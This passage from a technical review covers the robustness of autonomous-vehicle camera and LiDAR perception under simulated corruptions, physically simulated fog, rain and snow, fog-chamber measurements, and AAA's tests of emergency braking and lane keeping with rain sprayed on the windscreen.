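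LiDAR detectors with similar clean scores also differ widely on KITTI-C. Strong sunlight lowers PV-RCNN's score from 84.4 to 79.9 and 3DSSD's from 80.0 to 26.1. Crosstalk barely affects PV-RCNN but reduces 3DSSD to 46.5. Dong and colleagues suspect a trade-off between speed and robustness, because the two least robust LiDAR detectors, 3DSSD and PointPillars, were both designed for speed. The evidence is weak, since PointPillars loses 16 percent on average, hardly more than PointRCNN, and only 3DSSD stands out, at 24 percent. More recently, in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Han, Shen and colleagues (2026) made PointRCNN about 20 percent faster and raised its score under corruption by 3.3 points, partly by training on corrupted scans, so the trade-off is not strict.

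### Errors relative to a baseline

Kong and colleagues report the share of the clean score that a model keeps, which is the rPC under another name, but their main measure is the corruption error. For corruption $i$, with accuracy $A_{i,l}$ at severity level $l$, it is

$$\text{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1 - A_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1 - A^{\text{base}}_{i,l})}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a model's error relative to a baseline, averaged over all eight corruptions. An mCE of 100 percent matches the baseline, and lower is better. The baseline is a version of CenterPoint for detection and MinkUNet for segmentation. PointPillars has the highest mCE of all detectors on each of the three detection datasets, from 103 percent on nuScenes to 128 percent on Waymo Open.

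The segmentation results are much less consistent. Under crosstalk, GFNet's corruption error, with MinkUNet as the 100 percent baseline, is 199 percent on SemanticKITTI but 45 percent on nuScenes. Under motion blur the order reverses, with 62 percent on SemanticKITTI and 153 percent on nuScenes. Several other models, including CENet and PolarNet, change in the same direction as GFNet, which suggests that MinkUNet's own robustness differs between the datasets. The test settings differ too. For crosstalk, Kong and colleagues displace a share of points 5 to 12 times as large on nuScenes as on SemanticKITTI.

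These reversals weaken the study's conclusion that models that flatten the point cloud into an image are less robust than models that divide space into voxels (small cubes). That was true on SemanticKITTI, but on nuScenes two of the flattening models, FIDNet and CENet, were among the best under crosstalk. An engineer who picks a model using results from one dataset could choose badly for a car with a different LiDAR.

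### Camera-only detectors

On nuScenes-C, Dong and colleagues found that camera-only detectors lost 45 to 57 percent of their scores on average, while LiDAR detectors lost less than 20 percent. They warn against comparing these averages directly, since the LiDAR average covers 21 corruptions and the camera average 12. Only eight corruptions apply to both types of detector: the four kinds of weather, moving objects and the three deformations. On those eight, CenterPoint keeps 86 percent of its clean score and BEVFormer 61 percent, so the gap is slightly smaller but still large.

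Snow and image noise degrade camera-based detection the most. BEVFormer falls from 41.7 to 5.7 in snow and to about 14 or 15 under the two harshest kinds of noise. Strong sunlight has no effect, which is hard to believe of a real camera facing a low sun. Camera and LiDAR results in snow are also hard to compare, because Dong and colleagues use a physical model for snow in the point cloud but a general image filter for snow in the picture, so level 3 may not mean the same snowfall in both.

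RoboBEV covers more camera-based models. The next table gives each detector's clean NDS and the share of it that the detector keeps, averaged over three severity levels.

| Detector | Clean NDS | Lost cameras | Lost frames | Motion blur | Brightness | Fog | Darkness | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 68% | 62% | 63% | 95% | 93% | 66% | 45% |
| BEVFormer (base) | 51.7 | 61% | 58% | 52% | 81% | 79% | 49% | 36% |
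| Sparse4D | 54.4 | 53% | 48% | 46% | 73% | 71% | 46% | 42% |
| SOLOFusion | 53.8 | 71% | 64% | 68% | 80% | 83% | 49% | 26% |
| BEVDet (ResNet-50) | 37.7 | 66% | 51% | 55% | 68% | 65% | 29% | 17% |
| BEVDet (Swin) | 40.4 | 65% | 52% | 53% | 54% | 61% | 12% | 17% |

Xie and colleagues find that models with higher scores on clean images generally also score higher under corruption. However, Sparse4D leads DETR3D by 12 points on clean images but loses this lead under corruption, where both average about 30 over all eight corruptions.

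Snow and darkness do the most damage to models such as BEVDet, which estimate the depth of every pixel and use it to place image features on the map. Xie and colleagues measured the depth estimates of a related model, BEVDepth, and found the largest errors in these two conditions. DETR3D skips the depth step, but it also receives larger images than BEVDet (1,600 by 900 pixels, compared with 704 by 256) and had pretraining that most of the depth-based models lack. When Xie and colleagues gave one version of BEVDet similar pretraining, it kept more of its score in the dark, but still less than DETR3D did. The depth step is probably a real weakness, but these other differences make it look larger in the table than it is.

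The two BEVDet rows also suggest that the earlier finding that transformer backbones make segmentation more robust does not always extend to 3D detection. In darkness, the model with the Swin transformer backbone keeps 12 percent of its score, while the one with the convolutional ResNet-50 keeps 29 percent.

Even mild changes in lighting markedly increase errors in estimated speed. If a detected car's box is in the right place but has the wrong speed, the planner may wrongly predict whether the car will cross the automated vehicle's path.

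### Lost cameras and lost frames

RoboBEV simulates a camera crash by removing two, four or five of the six cameras. It simulates lost frames by dropping images at random with a probability of 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6. In both tests, 39 percent of the images remain on average over the three levels, yet the detectors in the table keep 48 to 71 percent of their NDS.

The way the NDS is calculated explains part of this. Half of the score comes from five error terms, which the benchmark measures only on objects that the detector has found, so a missed pedestrian on the car's blind side lowers only the mAP half. A detector that misses everything to the car's left can therefore still have a respectable NDS.

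Models that use earlier frames do not always cope better with missing ones. SOLOFusion, which combines a short and a long history of frames, keeps 64 percent of its score when frames go missing, compared with 56 percent for a version with only the short history and 51 percent for one with only the long history. But BEVFormer also uses earlier frames and does slightly worse than DETR3D, which uses none. Xie and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on how a model combines the frames and how many it uses. They also found that errors in BEVFormer's internal features build up over a run of corrupted images, although they stay smaller than without earlier frames.

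Camera faults also degrade performance on other tasks. TPVFormer, a model that predicts which cells of the space around the car are occupied, drops from an mIoU of 52.1 to 27.4 with lost cameras and to 22.9 with lost frames.

Even the mildest level removes two cameras, so these tests don't measure how much detection degrades when only one fails. That would arguably be the most useful number for a carmaker, because a car with one failed camera may have to keep driving for a while to reach a safe place to stop.

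### Motion blur and the pixel histogram

A pixel histogram counts how many pixels have each brightness value and ignores where they are. Xie and colleagues computed histograms over 300 nuScenes images and found that motion blur changed them the least, yet it cut BEVFormer's NDS from 51.7 to 27.0. Extra brightness shifted the whole histogram towards higher values and fog narrowed it, but the NDS fell only to 41.8 and 40.7, respectively.

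The likely reason is that blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours along a line. In the middle of a road or a patch of sky, these neighbours have almost the same value, so the pixels barely change. They change mainly at edges, which fill a small part of the image but carry most of the information about where an object begins and ends. Michaelis and colleagues had found something similar in 2D detection, where the amount of pixel change was a poor guide to how much detection worsened.

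A car that checks its cameras by monitoring overall brightness would therefore probably miss harmful motion blur. The finding also undermines one of Xie and colleagues' arguments. They defend the realism of their corruptions partly by showing that the histograms of their synthetic images resemble those of real bad-weather images. If histograms capture so little of what a detector needs, the resemblance is weak evidence. Their other check, training a detector with the synthetic corruptions, is better. It raised the detector's NDS on real night images from 8.5 to 12.5, still far below its daytime score of 38.7.

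### Choices that change the result

Using a single severity level takes less computation than using several, but it doesn't show where a detector's score drops sharply. Suppose detector A scores 70, 68, 65, 30 and 10 at five severity levels, and detector B scores 55, 52, 50, 45 and 40. Their averages are almost equal, at 48.6 and 48.4, but A is 15 points ahead at level 3 and B is 30 points ahead at level 5. Dong and colleagues average over five levels, while Han and colleagues create all their corrupted training scans at level 4 of 5.

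Whether a model has trained on the test corruptions matters even more. When Xie and colleagues added their own corruptions to BEVFormer's training, its NDS in snow rose from 18.6 to 38.1, while its score with lost cameras rose by only about one point. They advise against reporting such results on RoboBEV, because the benchmark is supposed to compare model designs. By contrast, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, pretrain part of their detector on all the corruption types of Dong and colleagues and then test it on the same types.

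Most of these tests also corrupt one sensor at a time, and Kong and colleagues list the lack of combined corruptions as a limitation of Robo3D. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) and *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) test detectors that use both LiDAR and cameras, and corrupt the two together.

Researchers chose the strengths and frequencies of the corruptions by judgement rather than from records of cars in service. RoboBEV gives the loss of five cameras the same weight as the loss of two, and Robo3D's heavy motion blur has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres on KITTI and 40 on nuScenes. A carmaker can't use an average over such levels to work out how much performance its fleet will lose in a year. The weather corruptions for LiDAR are closer to measurable conditions, because their settings include physical quantities such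 as the rate of snowfall or the depth of water on the road.

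## Simulating fog, rain and snow from their physics

A physical simulation calculates what a camera or LiDAR would have recorded at a given visibility in metres, rainfall in millimetres per hour, or other measurable weather quantity. Researchers can apply it to labelled clear-weather recordings and then plot a detector's score against visibility or rainfall instead of a severity level.

### Fog in camera images

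Light from a car passes through many thin slices of foggy air on its way to a camera, and each slice scatters a small, fixed share of it out of the line of sight. If this share is $\beta$ per metre (the attenuation coefficient), the fraction of light left after $d$ metres is

$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Each slice also scatters some daylight into the line of sight. From very far away, only this scattered daylight reaches the camera, and its brightness $L$ is that of the fog itself. A slice therefore removes a share $\beta$ of the current brightness $I$ and adds the same share of $L$. The result starts at the car's clear-weather brightness $R$ and moves towards $L$ with distance:

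$$\frac{dI}{dx} = \beta\,(L - I) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I = R\,t + L\,(1 - t)$$

Two objects at the same distance both gain $L(1-t)$, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks by the factor $t$. Visibility is the distance at which $t$ has fallen to 5 percent, which is $\ln(20)/\beta$ or about $3/\beta$. (Some fog models use 2 percent instead, which gives about $3.9/\beta$.)

For example, in fog with $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, visibility is 150 metres. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the fog has a brightness of 0.8 and a dark car has a brightness of 0.1.

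| Distance to the car | Light arriving unscattered | Brightness of the car in the image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 0.23 |
| 50 m | 37% | 0.54 |
| 100 m | 14% | 0.71 |
| 150 m | 5% | 0.77 |

At 50 metres, the car already looks more like the fog than like itself.

Applying the equation to a photograph requires the distance to every pixel. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, applied it to Cityscapes, whose images come from a pair of cameras. Comparing the two views gives a depth map with large holes and errors. The researchers divided each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour, treated each patch as a flat surface and filled gaps with the surface of a similar patch nearby. They then converted depth into distance along the line of sight, calculated $t$ for each pixel and smoothed it without blurring the edges of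 objects.

The result, Foggy Cityscapes, comes in five densities, from $\beta = 0.005$ (a visibility of 600 metres) to 0.06 (50 metres). Fog added to sunny photographs looked unconvincing because their sharp shadows remained. The high-quality part of the dataset therefore contains only 550 images, all with overcast skies.

They trained a segmentation model further on 498 of these images and tested it on 101 photographs of real fog, about half taken with a phone around Zurich and the rest found on the web. The original model had an mIoU of 34.9. Training at $\beta = 0.005$, 0.01 and 0.02 raised it to 37.6, 37.8 and 36.1. The quality of the simulated fog made some difference, since a cruder way of filling the depth map gave 36.2 instead of 37.8. The training schedule mattered more, since with a constant learning rate even the best fog gave only 34.4, slightly below the original model.

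Errors in the depth map still cause faults in the simulated fog. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) notes that the first Foggy Cityscapes blurs the fog across edges between near and distant objects and shows colour patterns on surfaces as variations in the fog. The paper reduces both faults by using the labelled outlines of objects. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids them by adding fog to computer-generated streets, where the depth is exact, but this means that the streets are artificial as well as the fog.

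### Fog in LiDAR scans

A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, so the echo from an object at distance $d$ weakens by

$$e^{-2\alpha d}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attenuation coefficient for the laser's light. With $\alpha = 0.02$ per metre, an object at 50 metres returns 14 percent of its clear-weather echo, compared with the 37 percent of light that reaches a camera.

The fog also produces its own echo through backscatter. This echo is strongest within the first few metres, because echo power falls with the square of the distance and is further reduced by attenuation. A LiDAR that reports only the strongest echo of each pulse places the point in mid-air when the fog's echo is stronger than the object's. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) shows a real foggy road with a hill on the left and open space on the right. False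 points fill only the right side, because the hill reflects enough light to produce a stronger echo than the fog.

For each point in a clear-weather scan, the program multiplies the intensity by $e^{-2\alpha d}$ and calculates the fog's echo in 10-centimetre steps along the beam. If the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, the program moves the point to where the fog's echo peaks, with some random scatter. Otherwise the point stays in place with its reduced intensity.

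Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog of varying density to clear scans, trained five detectors on the results, and tested them on 786 scans taken in real dense fog from the Seeing Through Fog dataset. The table gives AP for cars of moderate difficulty at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Clear weather | Dense fog | Dense fog, after training on simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 46.0 | 47.4 |
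| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 35.2 | 39.1 |

All five detectors improve on cars, but the training recovers only 3 to 13 percent of the performance gap between clear weather and dense fog. Much of the rest probably cannot be recovered by any training, because the laser light from distant cars never returns to the sensor. On pedestrians, three detectors improve and two get worse. PV-RCNN, the best detector on cars, is one of the two that get worse.

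In the fog simulation, a black car and a white van at the same distance vanish at the same fog density, whereas in real fog the black car would vanish first. The program needs to know how reflective each object is to compare its echo with the fog's. Hahner and colleagues gave every point the same reflectivity, which they chose so that the intensities resembled those in real fog. As a result, an object's brightness cancels out of the comparison, and only the distance and the fog density determine which echo is stronger.

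### Falling snow and wet roads

Snowflakes are large and sparse compared with fog droplets, so one laser beam may hit three flakes while the next hits none. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) scatters individual flakes around the sensor as opaque spheres. The number of flakes depends on the snowfall rate, up to 2.5 millimetres per hour, and their sizes come from published measurements of real snow. The program calculates what share of each beam's width each flake blocks. Each flake returns an echo in proportion to that share, and the rest of the beam goes on to the object. As with fog, the simulation places the point where the strongest echo is. Beams that hit no flakes stay unchanged, whereas an earlier simulation, LISA, weakened every point according to its distance.

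A second program simulates the wet road that usually comes with snow. A film of water reflects much of the light forwards, away from the sensor, and the program calculates the remaining echo from the depth of the water (0.1 to 1.2 millimetres) and the angle of the beam.

Hahner and colleagues applied the simulation to every tenth training scan and tested seven detectors on 1,404 scans of real heavy snowfall. This training raised PV-RCNN's AP for cars from 39.7 to 41.8, over a third of the way to its clear-weather score of 45.4. The other six detectors gained 0.5 to 1.5 points. Four of the seven did better with simulated snow alone than with simulated snow and wet ground, so it is doubtful that modelling wet ground helps. The snow scores are not comparable with the fog scores because the snow tests use stricter matching.

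Training on simulated fog did not help much in snow. PV-RCNN scored 38.2, lower than when it was trained only on clear scans, and the other detectors' scores changed by about half a point or less. This is some evidence that the physics matters and that the gains don't come merely from messier training data.

### Rain

Rain is harder to simulate than fog because nearby drops are individually visible. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019) and its extended version, *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020), render near and distant drops differently.

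Raindrops measure 0.1 to 10 millimetres, and most of those in view are too far away to fill a pixel. Even at 50 millimetres per hour, only 1.24 percent do. Together, the distant drops act like thin fog, with a transmission of

$$t = e^{-0.312\,r^{0.67}\,d}$$

where $r$ is the rain rate in millimetres per hour and $d$ the distance in kilometres. At 50 millimetres per hour, 81 percent of the light from an object 50 metres away arrives unscattered, and visibility is about 700 metres. By this formula, even a cloudburst of 200 millimetres per hour leaves a visibility of about 275 metres, which is better than in moderately dense fog.

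Raindrops of at least 1 millimetre that are close to the camera appear as streaks, because they fall at up to 10 metres per second and move a few centimetres during an exposure. A particle simulator calculates each drop's path from the rain rate and the car's speed. The program then picks a matching streak from a database of 20 kinds, each with ten variations for how drops wobble in the air. Each drop gathers light from 165 degrees of its surroundings, like a wide-angle lens, so the program also estimates the light from outside the picture. The process is slow, taking about two minutes per image for rain of 100 millimetres per hour.

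Halder and colleagues ran six detectors, all now old, on KITTI images with simulated rain of up to 200 millimetres per hour. At the highest rate, every detector lost at least 12 percent of its clear-weather score, and three lost 25 to 30 percent. Segmentation models on Cityscapes lost more, almost 60 percent in strong rain. ESPNet, among the top three in clear weather, lost 85 percent and came last. The researchers also simulated fog with visibilities from 750 down to 30 metres. Detection declined steadily as the fog thickened but erratically in rain, because a streak may or may not cross a given pedestrian.

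These rates are extreme for most places. The 2019 paper puts moderate rain at roughly 10 millimetres per hour and says that rates above 200 usually last only a few minutes outside the tropics. It also calls 100 millimetres per hour "a typical autumn shower", which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The lower rain rates matter most for everyday driving, and the detectors were fairly robust at those rates.

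### Realism without a number

The physical method used by Tremblay and colleagues adds rain streaks but leaves the streets dry and the sky as bright as before. They therefore compared it with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained here on real photographs of clear and rainy streets, and with a hybrid that adds physical streaks to the GAN's output. They asked 67 people to rate the realism of the rain. They also trained the detector YOLOv2 further on each kind of image and tested it on real photographs from nuScenes.

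| Extra training images | Realism (0 to 1) | mAP, clear | mAP, real rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.5 | 16.3 |
| Physical rain | 0.44 | 33.5 | 19.7 |
| GAN | 0.68 | 32.3 | 18.1 |
| Hybrid | 0.52 | 30.6 | 19.7 |

Real photographs of rain scored 0.77 for realism. The GAN images came closest, with convincing wet roads, though one showed the reflection of a pole that wasn't there. People found the physically simulated rain least realistic, but it helped the detector more than the GAN images did. Human ratings of realism are therefore a poor guide to an image's value for training. The GAN also offers no control over the amount of rain.

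Newer image generators are better and easier to use, but most still lack that control. *Cityscape-Adverse* (Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues, 2024) used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, to edit Cityscapes images with instructions such as "change the weather to rainy". This produced eight versions of the dataset: rain, fog, spring, autumn, snow, sun, night and dawn. Human reviewers checked the 500 test images in each version and rejected those in which the scene itself had changed. They kept between 93 percent (autumn) and 100 percent (sun, night and dawn), but they prioritized unchanged objects over full realism. Transformer models coped better with the edited images than convolutional models, as they did with artificial corruptions.

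The snow in these images can cover the ground, which the LiDAR snow simulation doesn't model. But the fog has no attenuation coefficient, so if a model's score falls by ten points on the foggy version, nobody can say whether that corresponds to a visibility of 50 metres or 500. Nothing ensures that the generated fog thickens correctly with distance or stays equally dense from one image to the next, either.

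Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly improved realism and consistency. *SceneCrafter* (2025) edits the views of several cameras together, and a segmentation model behaved similarly on its images and on real ones. For *HorizonWeaver* (2026), Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues collected 255,000 images in 13 categories of edits, and they report that users clearly preferred their results to those of earlier methods. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) compares generated images with real ones taken in bad weather and suggests that diffusion models may struggle with brightness and light. If so, generated night scenes would be less trustworthy than their perfect acceptance rate in *Cityscape-Adverse* implies.

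*WeatherCity* (2026) combines the two approaches. It reconstructs a recorded street in three dimensions, changes its appearance to suit the weather and adds 40,000 moving particles for rain or 16,000 for snow. The particle count could at least be linked to a rain rate. However, one of the paper's quality measures works against realism. It gives an edited image a higher score when a segmentation model's output for it is closer to the output for the original, so fog dense enough to make the model fail, as real fog does, would score badly.

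### How simulated weather compares with real weather

Researchers have mainly tested these simulators by checking whether training on their output raises scores in real bad weather. It usually does, but this is weak evidence that the simulated weather is accurate. Michaelis and colleagues also made detectors more robust by training them on photographs repainted as artworks, which don't resemble any weather.

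Tremblay and colleagues note that no falling rain is visible in the rainy nuScenes images, which are dark and gloomy, with blurred drops on the lens. Training on simulated rain streaks still improved detection on these images, so the detector must have learned something more general than how to detect objects through streaks.

In the same test, simulated streaks and haze seemed to lower detection scores less than real rain did. Real rain halved YOLOv2's score. (Another table in the paper gives lower scores for what seems to be the same test, but a similar loss.) Physics-based simulated rain of 200 millimetres per hour, far heavier than almost any real shower, lowered the score by 41 percent, from 34.6 to 20.4. The hybrid method lowered it too much, to 7.5 at 100 millimetres per hour, perhaps because the GAN also blurs the whole image. The comparison is rough because the tests used different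 photographs.

Direct comparisons with measurements are fewer and cover only parts of each simulation. Halder and colleagues checked their estimate of the light around a raindrop against panoramas that record the true light, and the rain rendered from each looked similar. They could not check the effect of the rain rate, because weather stations report hourly averages and the photographs are labelled only "rain" or "no rain". For LiDAR, the comparisons are by eye. The 2022 paper shows a real road under 0.53 millimetres of water next to a simulated one, and the 2021 paper shows that its fog forms the same half circle of false points as real fog. The two papers also assume different pulse lengths, 10 and 20 nanoseconds, for what appears to be the same model of LiDAR. An earlier fog simulation was based on measurements its developers took in a 30-metre fog chamber, but detectors trained on it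 did worse at detecting cars in real dense fog.

The physical simulators leave out much of what makes bad weather difficult. The camera simulators omit wet roads and their reflections, and none of the simulators adds the spray behind a lorry, snow lying over lane markings or drops on the lens. The fog equation uses one value of $L$ for the whole image, which is reasonable only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them, so it glows in patches instead of looking evenly grey.

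Most of these omissions make the simulated weather too easy. They matter least for daytime fog, because haze causes most of the degradation and the equation describes it well. A carmaker could reasonably use simulated fog to estimate the visibility at which a detector starts to miss distant cars. The rain curves are less useful for estimating such limits, because a camera that still works at 50 millimetres per hour in the simulation may fail in real drizzle once a few drops settle on its lens.

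## Physical tests with fog chambers, sprayed rain and dirty lenses

Physical tests expose a real sensor to real water or dirt. Researchers run them in chambers, where they can make fog or rain and measure its density, and on closed tracks, where they can also see whether a car brakes in time. The tests capture the effects of water and dirt on the sensor itself, which most simulations leave out.

### Making fog of a known density

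Much of the published work on fog comes from a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand run by CEREMA, a French public research body. The chamber is 30 metres long, 5.5 metres wide and 2 metres high. Nozzles spray water at high pressure to make droplets about the size of those in natural fog. A transmissometer measures visibility once a second from how much light gets through the air.

In a typical run described in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), Li, Duthon and colleagues filled the chamber with fog until visibility fell to about 10 metres, then let the droplets evaporate. In one run, visibility rose to more than 300 metres in about ten minutes. The scene stayed the same, so any change in the data had to come from the fog.

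The chamber can also produce two mixtures of droplets, with average diameters of 2 and 6 thousandths of a millimetre. These simulate radiation fog, which forms when the ground cools at night, and advection fog, which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface.

### LiDAR in fog

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, tested four automotive LiDARs in this chamber, two from Velodyne and two from Ibeo. A person carried boards of known reflectivity away from the sensors until the last laser point on each board disappeared. With visibility below 40 metres, the LiDARs could no longer detect even the brightest board, which reflects 90 percent of the light, at well under 25 metres. Three of the four had ranges within half a metre of each other, and the oldest did worse.

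A car that brakes at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay can stop within 25 metres from just under 50 km/h. That might be enough in a town, but not on a country road. The real limit is probably lower, because most clothing reflects less than the board. The boards also got wet, which made them shinier, so Bijelic and colleagues treat their distances as an upper bound.

One of the Velodyne LiDARs adjusts its laser power automatically. In bad weather it averaged level 5 out of 7, although more power would have increased its range. The researchers suspect that the control software counted strong echoes from nearby droplets as successful returns and therefore didn't raise the power. Artificial corruption would not reproduce this problem, because it alters a scan that the LiDAR recorded with its clear-weather settings.

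Some LiDARs can return the last echo of a pulse as well as the strongest, which helps when the strongest comes from the fog. In a static scene, the last echoes matched the clear-weather scan better than the strongest echoes did. But using several echoes and adjusting the noise threshold increased the range by only a few metres in total.

Li and colleagues measured how clear the air had to become before a newer Velodyne LiDAR gave the correct distance to an object. They placed boards, a mannequin, a car and traffic signs 5 to 27 metres away and fitted a statistical model to the results. The table gives the model's predictions for a nearly black surface and for the most reflective signs.

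| Distance | Visibility needed, nearly black surface | Visibility needed, highly reflective sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 80 m | 10 m |
| 15 m | 99 m | 11 m |
| 20 m | 103 m | 12 m |
| 25 m | 135 m | 14 m |

The predictions for dark surfaces are rough, with an average error of 22 metres for the darkest objects at 20 to 25 metres, but the difference between the columns is far too large to be model error. Parts of the same object also appeared at different times. The car's number plate appeared first, and its tyres and windows last. The mannequin's upper half appeared before its lower half, which reflected much less light.

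These differences are a problem for the LiDAR fog simulation by Hahner and colleagues, which gives every object the same reflectivity.

The measurements also suggest that dark objects vanish so early because the LiDAR detects the fog in front of them instead. At one laser point on the darkest board, 15 metres away, the measured distance was much too short until visibility reached 77 metres. By the fog equation, about 31 percent of the echo still returns at that visibility, which should be enough for a LiDAR rated at 200 metres for bright targets. But the LiDAR was set to report only the strongest echo, which in thicker fog most likely came from the fog rather than the board.

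### Cameras in fog

In *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter compared a standard camera with a gated camera in the same chamber. A gated camera sends out a laser pulse and opens its shutter a fraction of a microsecond later, when most of the light from nearby droplets has passed but light from more distant objects is still arriving. At a visibility of 30 to 40 metres, the standard camera showed only retroreflective objects, such as a construction sign, while the gated camera also showed the mannequins at the far end of the chamber.

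The researchers then added an oncoming car with its high beams on. The fog was thinner, with a visibility of 50 to 60 metres, but the headlights lit up the fog around them and hid everything in front of the car or close to it from the standard camera. The gated camera was unaffected because it filters out nearly all light except that of its own laser. Visibility in metres is therefore a poor guide to how a camera performs at night with oncoming traffic.

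They also measured how bright the boards looked to the standard camera. As the fog thickened, the white board got darker and the black one brighter, while the one in the middle hardly changed. The fog equation predicts this pattern, and it fitted the measurements well wherever the headlights lit the boards. The good fit is only weak evidence for the equation, though, because the researchers added a separate attenuation coefficient for scattered light from the headlights and chose four values to fit the data.

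### Rain in a hall

*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* also reports measurements from CARISSMA, a test hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. The researchers placed a pedestrian dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres and recorded it with a radar and a LiDAR. They tested rain of 16 and 98 millimetres per hour and fog with visibilities of 20 and 6 metres. They repeated each LiDAR measurement without the dummy and subtracted the resulting points to avoid counting raindrops as part of the pedestrian.

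In the heaviest rain, the radar recorded more points than expected at distances up to 15 metres, even though it keeps only points that recur over time. The extra points probably came from the rain rather than from objects. The researchers then adjusted standard formulas for signal loss to match their measurements. The adjusted formulas predicted the effect of weather better than the originals, which leave out false echoes and drops on the sensor.

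Artificial rain is hard to spread evenly. The Ingolstadt results contain an outlier at 15 metres, which the researchers attribute to an irregular patch of rain. *LIBRE* (2020), a dataset that compares LiDARs, reports that rain in the Japan Automobile Research Institute's weather chamber showed up in the scans as "rain pillars", and concludes that weather chambers need better rain systems. A detector tested there might fail because of pillars that don't exist outdoors, or it might ignore them easily because they stay in one place.

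Zhang and colleagues describe chamber tests in which a LiDAR could detect a person 47 metres away in moderate fog. In dense fog, it detected the person at only 13 metres, with very few points to identify them by.

### How chambers differ from roads

A fog chamber's length limits the conditions it can test. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, a LiDAR may lose a dark car at 60 metres, but a 30-metre chamber is too short to measure this. The published distances therefore come mostly from very dense fog, while a motorway driver is more likely to meet thinner fog and needs to see much farther.

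*Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* lists other differences between artificial and real weather. Artificial weather often varies less from place to place, its droplets can differ in detail, and the chamber walls may interfere with radar. Most chamber tests also leave out mud and slush.

Some larger sites let a test car drive through artificial weather instead of standing still. *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle's LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* describes a Korean proving ground with a straight road more than a kilometre long, where one lane can have rain of up to 50 millimetres per hour and fog is made with glycerine.

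Researchers can also leave a sensor outdoors and wait for bad weather, but they can't control the conditions. *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors* describes an earlier study with a roadside LiDAR. The study covered five rain events, none heavier than 8 millimetres per hour, which is half the rain rate of the lighter setting in Ingolstadt.

### Production cars under simulated rain

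Chamber tests usually measure only the sensor's output. For *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested whole cars to find out whether rain on the windscreen affects automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lane keeping. It used four 2020 models: a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan.

A nozzle sprayed one litre of water per minute over the windscreen while the wipers ran continuously at medium speed. The road stayed dry and the radar received no spray, so any difference came from the camera's view through the windscreen.

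In the braking test, each car drove towards a stationary soft dummy car at 25 or 35 mph (40 or 56 km/h), and the driver did not brake. AAA excluded the Tiguan because its AEB uses only radar. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision.

| Car | 40 km/h, dry | 40 km/h, spray | 56 km/h, dry | 56 km/h, spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
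| Toyota RAV4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

In its summary, AAA reports collisions in 17 percent of the runs with spray at the lower speed and 33 percent at the higher speed. The 17 percent seems to be based on 2 collisions in 12 planned runs. AAA stopped testing the RAV4 at the lower speed after two collisions to avoid damaging it, so the actual figure is 2 in 10 completed runs. At the higher speed, collisions rose from 2 in 12 dry runs to 4 in 12 with spray. Even if spray had no effect, a rise at least that large would happen about one time in three.

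The totals also don't show how much the cars differed. The RAV4 had five of the six collisions with spray and none in eight dry runs, which is very unlikely to be chance. The other two cars did no worse with spray than without it. The test therefore shows that rain on a windscreen can make a production AEB system fail, but not how common this is among cars on the road.

The RAV4's individual runs suggest that it detected the dummy car at first, because its collision warning came at about the same distance with spray as in dry runs. In one spray run at 40 km/h, however, it started braking only 7 metres before the dummy, compared with about 18 metres in dry runs. In the worst run, at 56 km/h, it started braking at the normal distance but still hit the dummy at 36 km/h, so it must have braked too weakly or stopped braking too early. Perhaps the water or a wiper blade blocked the camera's view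 of the dummy, but AAA does not give a cause.

In the lane-keeping test, the cars drove at 45 mph (72 km/h) while the driver barely touched the wheel. They crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 runs with spray, and the Tiguan left its lane in all four of its spray runs. AAA's summary gives no equivalent figure for dry runs, but the RAV4 left its lane once in those, and the Buick wandered from side to side.

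AAA also used a 15-centimetre plate with a random pattern of spots to stamp a mixture of dirt and insect remains onto the windscreen in front of the cameras. None of the cars hit the dummy at either speed, and lane keeping changed little. AAA cautions that it did not test denser patterns.

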